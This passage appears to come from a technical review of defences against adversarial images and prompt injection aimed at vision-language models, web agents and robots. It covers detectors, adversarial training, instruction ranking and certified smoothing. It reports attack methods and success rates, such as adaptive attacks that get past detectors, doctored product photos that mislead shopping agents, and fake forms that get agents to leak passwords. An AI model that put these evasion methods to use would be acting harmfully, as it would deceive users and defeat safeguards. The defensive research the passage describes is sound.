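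Tramèr and colleagues found a simpler method that works against many detectors. They altered the attack image until its internal features matched those of an ordinary image of a different kind, so a detector that examines those features finds nothing unusual. The transfer attacks on commercial models already match the features of a real photo, so they might get past such a detector without further changes, though this would need testing.

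The strongest recent evidence on detectors comes from text attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were detectors. An automated search that used each detector's confidence score as feedback got past three of them in over 90% of cases and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, such as a policy that required deleting a temporary file. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text.

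These rates assume an attacker who knows which detector the agent uses and can see its scores. A real attacker may lack that information, but this may not protect the agent much. The search beat MELON, another defence, which relies on a second, hidden run of the model, in 76% of cases when the attackers didn't know how it worked and in 95% when they did. Nasr and colleagues also say that their automated text attacks are less reliable than PGD is on images, so attackers who alter images probably have the better tool.

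False alarms are a problem even if the attacker makes no effort to evade the detector. Suppose an agent sees 10,000 images a day, one of them doctored, and the detector always catches the doctored one but also flags 1% of ordinary images. It will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. If $\pi$ is the share of images that are doctored, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

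$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 1\%$$

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. Developers can usually lower that rate by making the detector less sensitive, but then the detector misses more attacks.

False alarms also disrupt single tasks. If a shopping task involves 100 product photos, a 1% false alarm rate gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). The harm depends on how the agent responds. If it stopped to ask the user each time, it would be nearly useless. Ignoring the suspicious photo and relying on the title and price is less disruptive, but that won't work if the user asked for a chair that looks like the one in a picture.

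### Warnings and second captions

Wu and colleagues attacked the small open captioner in a GPT-4o web agent and tested several defences. Without a defence, the attack reached its goal in 31% of tasks.

The first defense was a prompt that separated the page's content from the user's request and instructed GPT-4o to trust the screenshot over the text if the two disagreed, and to ignore suspicious instructions. This did not help, and neither did a stricter warning to stop as soon as it noticed a contradiction. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the page's text before acting on it lowered the attack's success rate to 27.5%, a difference of seven tasks out of 200, which could be chance.

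Warnings have done no better against adaptive text attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested one defence that marks off trusted text and another that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

Warnings may not help against altered photos. Zhang and colleagues showed commercial models a $50 watch next to a $440 Casio and asked which to buy. All the models recommended the Casio, but they all switched to the cheaper watch after the researchers altered its photo to match the features of a Rolex. The photo contained no instruction for the models to ignore, and the recommendation was reasonable for a model that had mistaken the watch for a Rolex.

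A more promising defence is to compare two descriptions of the same thing. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o caption every image on the page separately and replace any text that disagreed with its captions. This cut the attack's success to nearly zero. However, 70% of the pages in their tests had more than ten images, so the check needed many extra calls to the model. The attacker had also prepared the image only for the small captioner. In a separate test, a transfer attack had corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so Wu and colleagues calculated, without running the attack, that an attacker who targeted the new captioner could succeed in at most 38% of tasks.

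Text in or around a picture can also expose a false reading. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photo in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes, which show the drug's name, needed a budget of 32/255 instead of the usual 8/255. Longer answers sometimes exposed the attack too. xAI's Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes and called them Air Jordans, which an attentive user would notice. An agent could therefore state what it sees in each photo and compare that with the listing. But in a web shop, the seller usually supplies both the photo and the listing, and can make the two agree.

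### Asking the question in several ways

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) aims to protect the model by changing the user's question and leaving the image as it is. A language model rewrites the question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The VLM answers all 15, the language model combines each set of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the five results decides the final answer. The idea is that a perturbation optimised for one wording may not work for the others.

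This defence did face adaptive attacks, which averaged the gradient over different rewordings, different ways of splitting the question, or both. The table shows the share of correct answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B on object-recognition tasks (ImageNet-D) and questions about photos (VQA-v2). On unaltered images, the undefended model scored 62.5% on ImageNet-D and 86.2% on VQA-v2.

| Attack | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQA-v2, no defence | VQA-v2, PDA |
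|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 25% | 57% | 45% | 75% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 17% | 54% | 39% | 72% |
| Averaged over rewordings | 20% | 53% | 41% | 72% |
| Averaged over splits | 23% | 55% | 40% | 70% |
| Averaged over both | 21% | 54% | 42% | 74% |

Several results in the table suggest that the attacks were weak, which may be partly why the defence seems to hold up well. Quadrupling the perturbation budget lowered PDA's accuracy by only three percentage points. On VQA-v2, the attack that accounted for both sources of randomness did less damage than either attack that accounted for only one. Undefended LLaVA still answered 39% of the VQA-v2 questions correctly at 8/255, although Bailey and colleagues could make it write an exact sentence nearly every time with half that budget. A better attack would probably lower PDA's accuracy further, but this test doesn't show by how much.

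The basic PGD attack also wasn't designed to withstand JPEG compression, which alone raised accuracy under the attack to 51% and 68%. Much of PDA's benefit in that test may therefore come from disrupting an attack that hadn't been adapted to it. Combining PDA with JPEG compression gave higher accuracy than either alone, at 61% and 77%.

PDA is also untested on agents, and it would slow them down. The full version took 15.5 seconds per image and the lightest took 5.5, compared with 4.5 without the defense, and an agent may look at dozens of screens in one task. More importantly, universal perturbations work across many requests, and feature-matching attacks don't involve the request. If an altered photo makes a sofa look like a red chair to the model, five differently worded questions may all get the same wrong answer.

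### When the attacker can try again

An attacker can usually prepare several images and test them in private, through a company's programming interface or a second account, before publishing one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a defence that stops 95% of attempts may then give little protection. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

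$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

which passes 50% at 14 attempts and reaches 90% at 45. In practice the attempts may not be independent, since a defence that stops one image may stop similar ones for the same reason. Even so, a success rate measured over single attempts understates the risk from a patient attacker.

Zhang and colleagues used only basic PGD on public CLIP models, and whatever protections commercial products had in early 2026 did not reliably stop it. In one test, they altered a photo of a toy watch made of candy to match an Apple Watch, then gave ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, a screenshot of Amazon search results that included the photo. The agent recommended the toy as "more premium" than the other watches. This was a single example, and the agent gave advice but did not buy anything.

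Filters and detectors may still be worth using against attackers who don't test their images or who copy an old attack. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for this limited purpose, as part of a broader defence.

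## Can a model be trained to resist the attacks?

Training can make a vision-language model much harder to fool with faint perturbations, sometimes with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The protection weakens when the attacker uses a larger perturbation, a different kind of change or a better attack than the developers trained against. Most of the evidence comes from models that describe photos or answer questions about them, and very little comes from agents.

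### Training on the worst case

In adversarial training, developers show the model attacked inputs together with the correct answers. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the problem for a whole VLM, which amounts to

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\ x+\delta,\ p,\ y)\Big]$$

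where $x$ is an image, $p$ the prompt, $y$ the correct answer and $\theta$ the model's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's part, which is to find the perturbation within the budget that makes the correct answer least likely. The outer minimum is the developer's part, which is to adjust the weights so that the loss stays small even on that image. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all training examples. Every change to the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so developers have to attack the images afresh throughout training.

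Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Each PGD step takes a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. With ten steps per example, plus one more pair of passes to update the weights, adversarial training needs eleven pairs where ordinary training needs one. A training run that normally takes a month would take almost a year on the same computers. Malik and colleagues used three steps, or four pairs of passes, and found that five steps gave slightly worse results.

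The formula also requires developers to decide in advance what the attacker may change. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) consider this a more basic drawback than the cost. Because developers train against the attacks they know, attackers look for others.

### Retraining only the vision encoder

Retraining only the vision encoder and putting it back into the VLM takes much less computation than retraining the whole VLM, because the training doesn't involve the far larger language model. Two early methods, TeCoA and FARE, did this with CLIP. TeCoA trains the encoder to match an altered photo with the text of its correct label. FARE needs no labels, and trains the encoder to give an altered photo nearly the same features that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one.

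The new encoder has to stay close to the original, or the language model will no longer be able to use its features. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust-LLaVA* that this limits how robust the encoder can become. FARE, for example, makes only two passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. Malik and colleagues instead used encoders from AdvXL, a project that applied adversarial training from the start on web-scale data, and trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with them. According to Zaremba and colleagues, the best AdvXL classifier was trained on about 5 billion examples. It labels 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly, and 71% when an attacker has a budget of 4/255.

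Robust-LLaVA scored 76.6 on captions for photos attacked with that budget, compared with 35.1 for FARE and 3.6 for ordinary CLIP. These are CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption matches ones written by people and can exceed 100. On unaltered photos, Robust-LLaVA scored 110.4, FARE 117.3 and ordinary CLIP 126.5.

The AdvXL encoders in Robust-LLaVA had received a final round of adversarial training on ImageNet. The 2026 study by Malik and colleagues also tested encoders without that round. The table shows CIDEr scores for captions and the share of correct answers to questions about text in photos. All the attacks used the model's gradients and were designed only to make its output wrong. The "strong" attack also used several correct answers per image, and it was repeated at higher numerical precision on the most resistant images.

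| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 strong | Text, no attack | Text, 4/255 | Text, 8/255 strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 6.2% | 0% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 15.5% | 5.7% |
| AdvXL-H, with ImageNet round | 106.3 | 92.1 | 43.9 | 21.0% | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| AdvXL-H, without it | 122.7 | 109.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 17.8% |

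The last row shows that a model can be made robust without losing much accuracy on ordinary images. The ImageNet round halved the model's accuracy on questions about text, probably because ImageNet's labels name objects, so training on them does little to make an encoder preserve the shapes of letters. This loss matters for computer-use agents, which spend much of their time reading. Even the best encoder lost more than half of its correct answers about text under the strong attack, and many attacks on agents use twice that budget. The ordinary CLIP encoder in this comparison took images of 336 × 336 pixels, a size at which most of the text on a full screenshot would be illegible, so these results provide little evidence about screens.

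Malik and colleagues then applied adversarial training to the rest of the VLM. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the average caption score on unaltered photos fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the strong attack fell to zero. With a robust encoder, adversarial training raised the share of correct answers under the strong attack from 25.9% to 30.2%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. It worked best when the encoder's weights were left unchanged, and retraining the encoder along with the rest lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. The robust features seem to be hard to learn, and retraining the encoder seems to damage them easily.

 

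Targeted attacks, which aim to produce a particular output, are a greater threat to an agent's user than untargeted ones. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports tests of targeted attacks on Δ²LLaVA, a version of LLaVA whose developers used adversarial training both for the encoder and later, when teaching the model to follow instructions. One target output was a command to send an email. TeCoA and FARE withstood the attacks at a budget of 4/255 but were vulnerable at 16/255, while Δ²LLaVA withstood them at both budgets.

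### Robots and web agents

Xu and colleagues, who designed the EDPA patch for attacking robots, also retrained OpenVLA's vision encoder to resist it. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the new encoder, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{orig}}$ the original, $v$ a camera image and $v \oplus \delta$ the same image with a patch, they minimise

$$\alpha\,\big\|\mathcal{E}(v) - \mathcal{E}_{\text{orig}}(v)\big\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\big\|\mathcal{E}(v \oplus \delta) - \mathcal{E}_{\text{orig}}(v)\big\|^2$$

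The first term keeps the features of ordinary images the same, so the rest of the robot's model can stay unchanged. The second pulls the features of a patched image back to those of the same image without the patch. The training used every intermediate version of the patch and regularly restarted the patch from random noise, so the encoder would not learn to resist only one pattern.

These are OpenVLA's failure rates in the LIBERO simulator, averaged over its four sets of tasks:

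| What the camera saw | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Patch of random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA patch | 100% | 65.8% |
| Patch that pushes movements to their extremes | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| Patch that disturbs the arm's direction | 97.4% | 61.4% |

A patch of random noise made little difference to the retrained model, so the training largely removed the effect of having a strange object in view. Optimised patches still made the robot fail most of the time. Under EDPA, the failure rate fell to 39.4% on tasks that test spatial arrangement but only to 91.2% on long tasks, perhaps because a long task gives the robot more chances to go wrong.

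Xu and colleagues do not say whether they optimised new patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused the old ones, an attacker with the new weights could probably do more damage than the table shows. They also trained and tested with a single patch size.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites work in which adversarial training on one input channel made a model less robust to attacks on the others, which is a problem for robots with several kinds of sensor.

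Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed DMAST, an adversarial training method for web agents, in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*. Their attacker adds code to a web page, for example to display a fake error message with a form, to get the agent to reveal a password or other private data. The code changes both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, a text list of the page's elements that many agents also read.

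DMAST trains a small open model, Gemma-3-12B, in three stages. The model first imitates successful runs by a larger version of Gemma. It then practises on attacked pages, where the correct action is the one the larger model took on the clean page. The example reasoning for these pages discusses only the task. Finally, the model plays both attacker and agent, and learns from the results of each game. The agent wins only if it finishes the task without revealing the data the attacker wants, so it cannot win by refusing to act.

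Liu and colleagues tested the agent on 28 kinds of short browser task from the MiniWob++ benchmark, none of which it was trained on, and on 100 harder tasks from VisualWebArena.

| Agent | Data leaked, MiniWob++ | Task done, MiniWob++ | Data leaked, VisualWebArena | Task done, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Original model with a warning | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
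| DMAST | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| DMAST with a warning | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Training clearly reduced leaks on both benchmarks, but a warning in the prompt prevented more. Liu and colleagues argue that the warning made the agent too cautious to finish its tasks. Their evidence is thin: a difference of about three tasks in VisualWebArena, and no reduction in completed tasks on MiniWob++. The training's advantage in completed tasks is convincing only on MiniWob++, where it is much larger than the margin of error.

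A fixed model wrote the attacks in this test, although the attacker had adapted during training. In a separate comparison, five rounds of training tripled the attacker's success rate, so a determined attacker would probably do better than the results in the table. None of the attacks used gradients to alter pixels. DMAST may teach an agent to distrust a fake form, but nobody has shown that it helps against an optimised product photo.

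### Ranking instructions by source

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's rules usually come first, then the user's request, and commands in web pages, files or tool results come last. The training examples contain conflicts, such as a page that tells the agent to forward an email when the user asked only for a summary. The model learns to ignore the lower-ranked command.

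Training a model to rank instructions by source can work when the model reads the command as text and can tell where it came from. But an altered photo may contain no command to rank. The photo that made commercial models mistake a cheap watch for a Rolex, for example, misled them about a product without giving an order. An attacker with the weights can also optimise a patch to make a chosen output more likely. The gradient is computed through the whole model, including what it learned about ranking instructions, so the attacker can search for an image that overcomes that training.

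In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested a similar protection, an instruction in the prompt to ignore any text in the image. The image contained an insulting sentence, and the researchers used PGD with a budget of 16/255 to try to make the model repeat it. They began the model's answer with a correct description of the picture, so the model only had to avoid adding the insult. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attacker is further from success.

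With ordinary LLaVA, the instruction did not help. The attack's loss after 100 steps was 2.9 with the instruction and 6.4 without it, and the attack succeeded within 300 steps despite the instruction. The instruction made almost no difference to a model with a FARE encoder. With Δ²LLaVA, it raised the loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. These are averages of only two runs, and the instruction had little effect when the researchers did not supply the beginning of the answer. But the pattern suggests that a model can follow a protective rule about an image only if it still perceives the image correctly.

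### Does more time to reason help?

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their o1 models became harder to attack when they reasoned for longer, without adversarial training. In many text experiments, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero. For instance, longer reasoning nearly always stopped o1 from obeying commands planted in a web page. It also helped against attackers who used gradients to optimise the model's internal representation of a piece of text, but these attackers succeeded almost every time if they could change enough of it.

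The image results were weaker. Zaremba and colleagues used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photos that other researchers had altered with a budget of 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. As McDonald and colleagues point out, the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the longest reasoning tested. Reasoning also improved accuracy on the unaltered photos, so part of the gain may not come from resisting attacks. Nobody had optimised the photos for o1, so a direct attack on it could well have done better.

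McDonald and colleagues then ran the same photos through several open models, with and without an instruction to describe the image before answering. The models chose from 30 labels.

| Model | Unaltered, short answer | Unaltered, with reasoning | Altered, short answer | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
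| Δ²LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On altered photos, reasoning helped the two robust models by about ten percentage points and ordinary LLaVA by less. This difference is small for a test with 200 photos. But reasoning also helped two much larger models without adversarial training only a little on a harder version of the test with 1,000 labels. It raised Llama-3.2-Vision-90B from 27.0% to 27.5% on altered photos and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B from 13.0% to 18.0%. InternVL 3.5, a model built for long reasoning, gained significantly from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after McDonald and colleagues made its encoder more robust.

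One of their examples shows why. LLaVA described an altered photo of an American coot, a water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to pick a label from that description alone, it chose "seashore", however long it reasoned. Δ²LLaVA described the photo as showing a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude gave the right answer when it reasoned more. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning modes barely changed the success of FRA-Attack on commercial models, which fits this explanation.

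### Larger budgets and better attacks

McDonald and colleagues also counted how many PGD steps it took to make a model give a wrong one-word answer about an object's colour, shape or texture. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, ordinary LLaVA failed after 5.7 steps on average and the FARE model after 18.8. With 64/255, the figures were 6.2 and 6.7, so FARE's advantage almost vanished. The FARE encoder was trained against perturbations of only 2/255. Δ²LLaVA, which was trained at 8/255, withstood all 100 steps at the smaller budget but failed after about 25 at the larger one.

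Patches pose a different problem because an attacker can change their pixels by up to the full 255 levels. An encoder trained only on faint changes across the whole image has had no training on patches. Xu and colleagues, who proposed the PDA defence, say that adversarial training often generalises poorly to unfamiliar attacks.

Even within the same budget, the attacker has the advantage of moving last. Developers fix the weights when training ends, and an attacker can then study the model for as long as they like. In the 2026 study by Malik and colleagues, the best encoder's caption score at 8/255 was 87.8 under a simpler attack and 57.2 under the strong one. Δ²LLaVA faced a fairly short test of 100 PGD steps, and Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on classifiers showed that a better-designed attack often overturns a good first result.

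There is good evidence that newer models can resist attacks better. Under attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255, ordinary LLaVA answered none of a set of questions about photos correctly, while the FARE model answered 23% and Δ²LLaVA answered 61%. To make Δ²LLaVA call a ball a cube, PGD also had to draw something like a cube in the picture, whereas ordinary LLaVA gave the wrong answer when the ball still looked round. A person could notice a drawn cube, so the attacker loses much of the advantage of a hidden perturbation.

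The evidence for commercial models is less clear. M-Attack worked far less often on GPT-5.4 than on OpenAI's earlier models, though newer attacks regained much of the lost success rate. The drop could reflect more robust training, or the newer encoders may just be less similar to the open ones the attacker used to optimise the images. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because that would require a test with the models' own gradients.

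## What can be proved about a model's answer to one altered image?

Developers who test a defence against known attacks learn only that those attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes a stated property of the output, whatever method the attacker uses. For a model $g$ that gives an image $x$ a label, it usually takes the form

$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| < R$$

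Researchers have proved such statements for image classifiers and, more recently, for VLMs whose answers fall into a few classes. For faint changes to a whole image, the proofs cover only changes far smaller than those most of the attacks described so far allow. Certificates against patches cover larger changes, but the main ones apply only to image classifiers.

A certified answer can still be wrong, because the proof shows only that the answer stays the same. The lack of a certificate doesn't mean an attack exists, since the method may be too weak to rule one out.

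### Why not check the network directly?

Exact verification either finds a perturbation that changes the answer or proves that there is none. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off, and each combination of settings gives a different linear function. With $n$ units, there are up to $2^n$ combinations to rule out. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had handled more than about 100,000 units, and then only in networks whose training had limited what they could learn. A 224 × 224 colour image has more input values than that, without counting the VLM's own units. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, September 2025) still described most formal verification methods as limited to models much smaller than those in practical use.

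Conservative methods need less computation. Some compute, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the attacker could cause. If the ranges become too wide, the method cannot certify the image, even when no attack exists. As of 2019, these methods had not scaled to networks large enough for ImageNet either.

### Adding noise and counting votes

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of every copy, and runs the model on each one. The most common label becomes the answer. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the model's answer to the image without noise.

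Suppose the top label has a probability of at least $p$ under the noise, with $p$ above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

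The proof starts from the fact that a perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. A small shift leaves the old and new clouds largely overlapping, so the vote can't change much. To find out how much, Cohen and colleagues considered every possible model that gives the top label with probability $p$ before the shift, and looked for the one that would lose the most votes. That model separates the labels with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. After the shift, it gives the top label with probability

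$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$. Any real model does at least as well. The proof needs no facts about the network except $p$, so it works for a network of any size. For the same reason, nobody can enlarge $R$ without knowing more about the model. For every longer perturbation, there is some model with the same $p$ whose vote would change.

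With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 0.58. An attacker could use all of that length to change one colour value by 148 brightness levels, or spread it over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image and change each by about 0.4 of a level. By comparison, a change of 16/255 to every value has a length of

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 24.3$$

which is about 42 times $R$. To cover it at the same $p$, $\sigma$ would have to be about 10.5, so the noise would typically be ten times as large as the difference between black and white.

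Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers on noisy ImageNet photos and measured how many photos the classifiers could both label correctly and certify. The second column of the table converts each radius into a change of the same size to every value of a 224 × 224 image.

| Certified radius | Equal change to every value | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 levels | 49% | 67% |
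| 1.0 | 0.7 levels | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 levels | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 levels | 12% | 44% |

Accuracy without an attack falls as well, because larger radii call for more noise.

### The cost of estimating $p$

No one can compute $p$ exactly, so developers estimate a lower bound by sampling. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, then with confidence $1-\alpha$

$$p \ge \alpha^{1/n}$$

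To show that $p$ is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, a developer needs $0.001^{1/n} \ge 0.99$, which takes 688 model calls even if every copy agrees. Further calls add little to the radius, which reaches only $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 when $\sigma = 0.25$, with 100,000 copies in full agreement. Covering a length of 24.3 with the same noise would take more than $10^{2000}$ calls.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image to compute their certificates, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photo. Taking the vote without computing a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12% of ordinary photos because the vote was too close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote towards a tie, so that the system often gives no answer.

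### Does a sharper image help?

Higher resolution neither widens nor closes the gap between $R$ and the length of a fixed per-pixel change. That length grows with the square root of the number of pixels, which does not appear in the formula for $R$, but Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images also tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels in a 224 × 224 photo produces a 56 × 56 photo with a quarter of the noise, so the larger photo can tolerate about four times as much noise before its subject becomes unrecognizable. A change of 16/255 to every value is also four times as long in the larger photo, so the two effects cancel out.

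Reducing noise with a $\sigma$ of 10.5 to 0.25 by the same averaging would require blocks of about 42 × 42 pixels, leaving a picture about five blocks wide. A model might still tell a beach from a forest, but it couldn't read a price. Higher resolution also helps screenshots less than photos, because much of a screenshot's content is small text that averaging destroys.

Ordinary models handle noisy images badly, and retraining a large VLM on them takes a lot of compute. Developers can instead put a denoiser in front of the model. Since the proof assumes nothing about the model, it still holds when the denoiser and the VLM are treated as one model. A better denoiser raises $p$ and therefore $R$. Unlike a purifier used only as a filter, this arrangement has a proven guarantee. The guarantee depends on the added noise and the vote count, so it would hold even if the attacker knew every weight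 of the denoiser. But a denoiser can only estimate details that the noise has erased, so it makes moderate noise practical but not a $\sigma$ of 10.5.

### From labels to written answers

A VLM can word the same answer in many ways. If each wording counted as a separate label, no label would win a majority. Seferis and colleagues therefore use a second model, which they call an oracle, to sort the answers into classes. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", a robot's basic commands, or groups of sentences with the same meaning. The system then counts the votes for each class, and the certificate covers the winning class.

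The oracle can make mistakes. For two classes, Seferis and colleagues assume that it mislabels a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. If $q$ is the lower bound that comes from the oracle's labels, the bound for the true class is

$$p = \frac{q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

For example, $q = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$ give $p \approx 0.97$. Whenever $q$ is above one half, this formula gives a $p$ at least as large as $q$, so they conclude that developers can safely use $q$ in place of $p$ without knowing $\varepsilon$.

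The conclusion assumes that the oracle has the same error rate for both classes, which may not hold in practice. Suppose the oracle mistakes 10% of harmful answers for harmless ones but never makes the opposite mistake. If it labels 52% of the noisy copies "harmless", only about 47% of the answers really are harmless, and the certificate is for the wrong class. The certificate for the oracle's own label is still valid, because the VLM and the oracle together form a classifier.

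Sampling costs more with a VLM, since each sample is a full written answer. Seferis and colleagues derived an approximate rule for the average radius with $n$ samples, as a share of the radius with unlimited samples:

$$\frac{\bar R(n)}{\bar R(\infty)} \approx 1 - 1.64\,\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 99.9% confidence, $z_\alpha$ is about 3.29, which gives 46% for 100 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The rule assumes that the top class nearly always has a probability of at least 0.7. They tested it on LLaVA 1.6 with harmful requests, using Gemma 2 as the oracle and $\sigma = 0.5$. As predicted, 100 samples gave about half the radius that 10,000 did. Certification on four A100 graphics processors took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000, compared with about 1.6 seconds for a normal answer. They describe the loss from using fewer samples as minimal, but half the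 radius seems like more than a minimal loss.

In this experiment, a certificate means that most noisy copies of the image would still lead to a refusal after any change to the image within the radius. Even if all 10,000 samples agree, that radius can't exceed about 1.6, so the certificate doesn't cover a budget of 16/255. For one request, the model gave mostly harmful answers under noise, so there was no refusal to certify. Each certificate also applies only to one image with one unchanged request.

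How well the guarantee protects an agent's user depends on the choice of classes. If the only classes are "harmful" and "harmless", an attacker can still make a shopping agent recommend another product, because both recommendations are harmless. To rule that out, the developer would have to certify the product or the click itself. The votes would then be split among several similar products, so $p$ would probably be lower.

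### Changing the image and the text together

A seller can alter a product's photo and description at the same time. Separate certificates for the photo and the description don't cover this, because each change alone may remove almost all of the top answer's lead, and the two together can change the answer.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, proved a joint certificate. They add Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replace some of the text tokens. For each noisy text $z_1$ and noisy image $z_2$, they compare how likely the pair is with and without the attack:

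$$\gamma(z_1, z_2) = \frac{p(z_1 \mid \text{attacked text})}{p(z_1 \mid \text{original text})} \times \frac{p(z_2 \mid \text{attacked image})}{p(z_2 \mid \text{original image})}$$

The worst possible model gives the right answer only on pairs with a low $\gamma$, and the attack makes these pairs rarer. A single cut-off on the product defines this worst case. Separate cut-offs for text and image generally can't reproduce it, so the two certificates don't combine.

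The method was tested on LLaVA-Guard, a VLM that labels content as safe or unsafe. The examples were memes whose picture and caption were each safe alone but unsafe together. The attacker could change the picture and add tokens to the end of the text, and tried to get the meme labeled "safe". The table gives averages over about 100 examples, each of which at least one method could certify.

| Certificate | Image radius | Added tokens |
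|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker adds one token, and the certified radius is smaller when the attacker adds three. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covered only 0.33 tokens on average. Changing one or two words was often enough to make such a meme safe or unsafe.

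These radii are larger than those for ImageNet largely because Delattre and colleagues used a different voting rule. Their filter labels a meme unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies get that label, instead of more than half. With a threshold $\tau$, the image-only radius becomes

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right)$$

At $\sigma = 1$, the low threshold adds 3.9 to the radius, about as much as the entire average in the table. The paper calls this threshold conservative, which is fair for a filter that should rarely miss a threat, but about one flagged copy in 22,000 is then enough to block a harmless post. The rule doesn't help in choosing between two products, since both could easily pass such a low threshold.

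The full joint certificate took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 graphics processor, while certifying the image alone took 156 seconds. A faster version of the joint certificate took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes.

### Covering up a patch

Smoothing in this form can't handle patches. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, and changing each one by the full brightness range produces a change of length about 55. However, the attacker leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and a proof can use that. If the defender covers the whole patch, its content can't affect the model's answer, however extreme it is.

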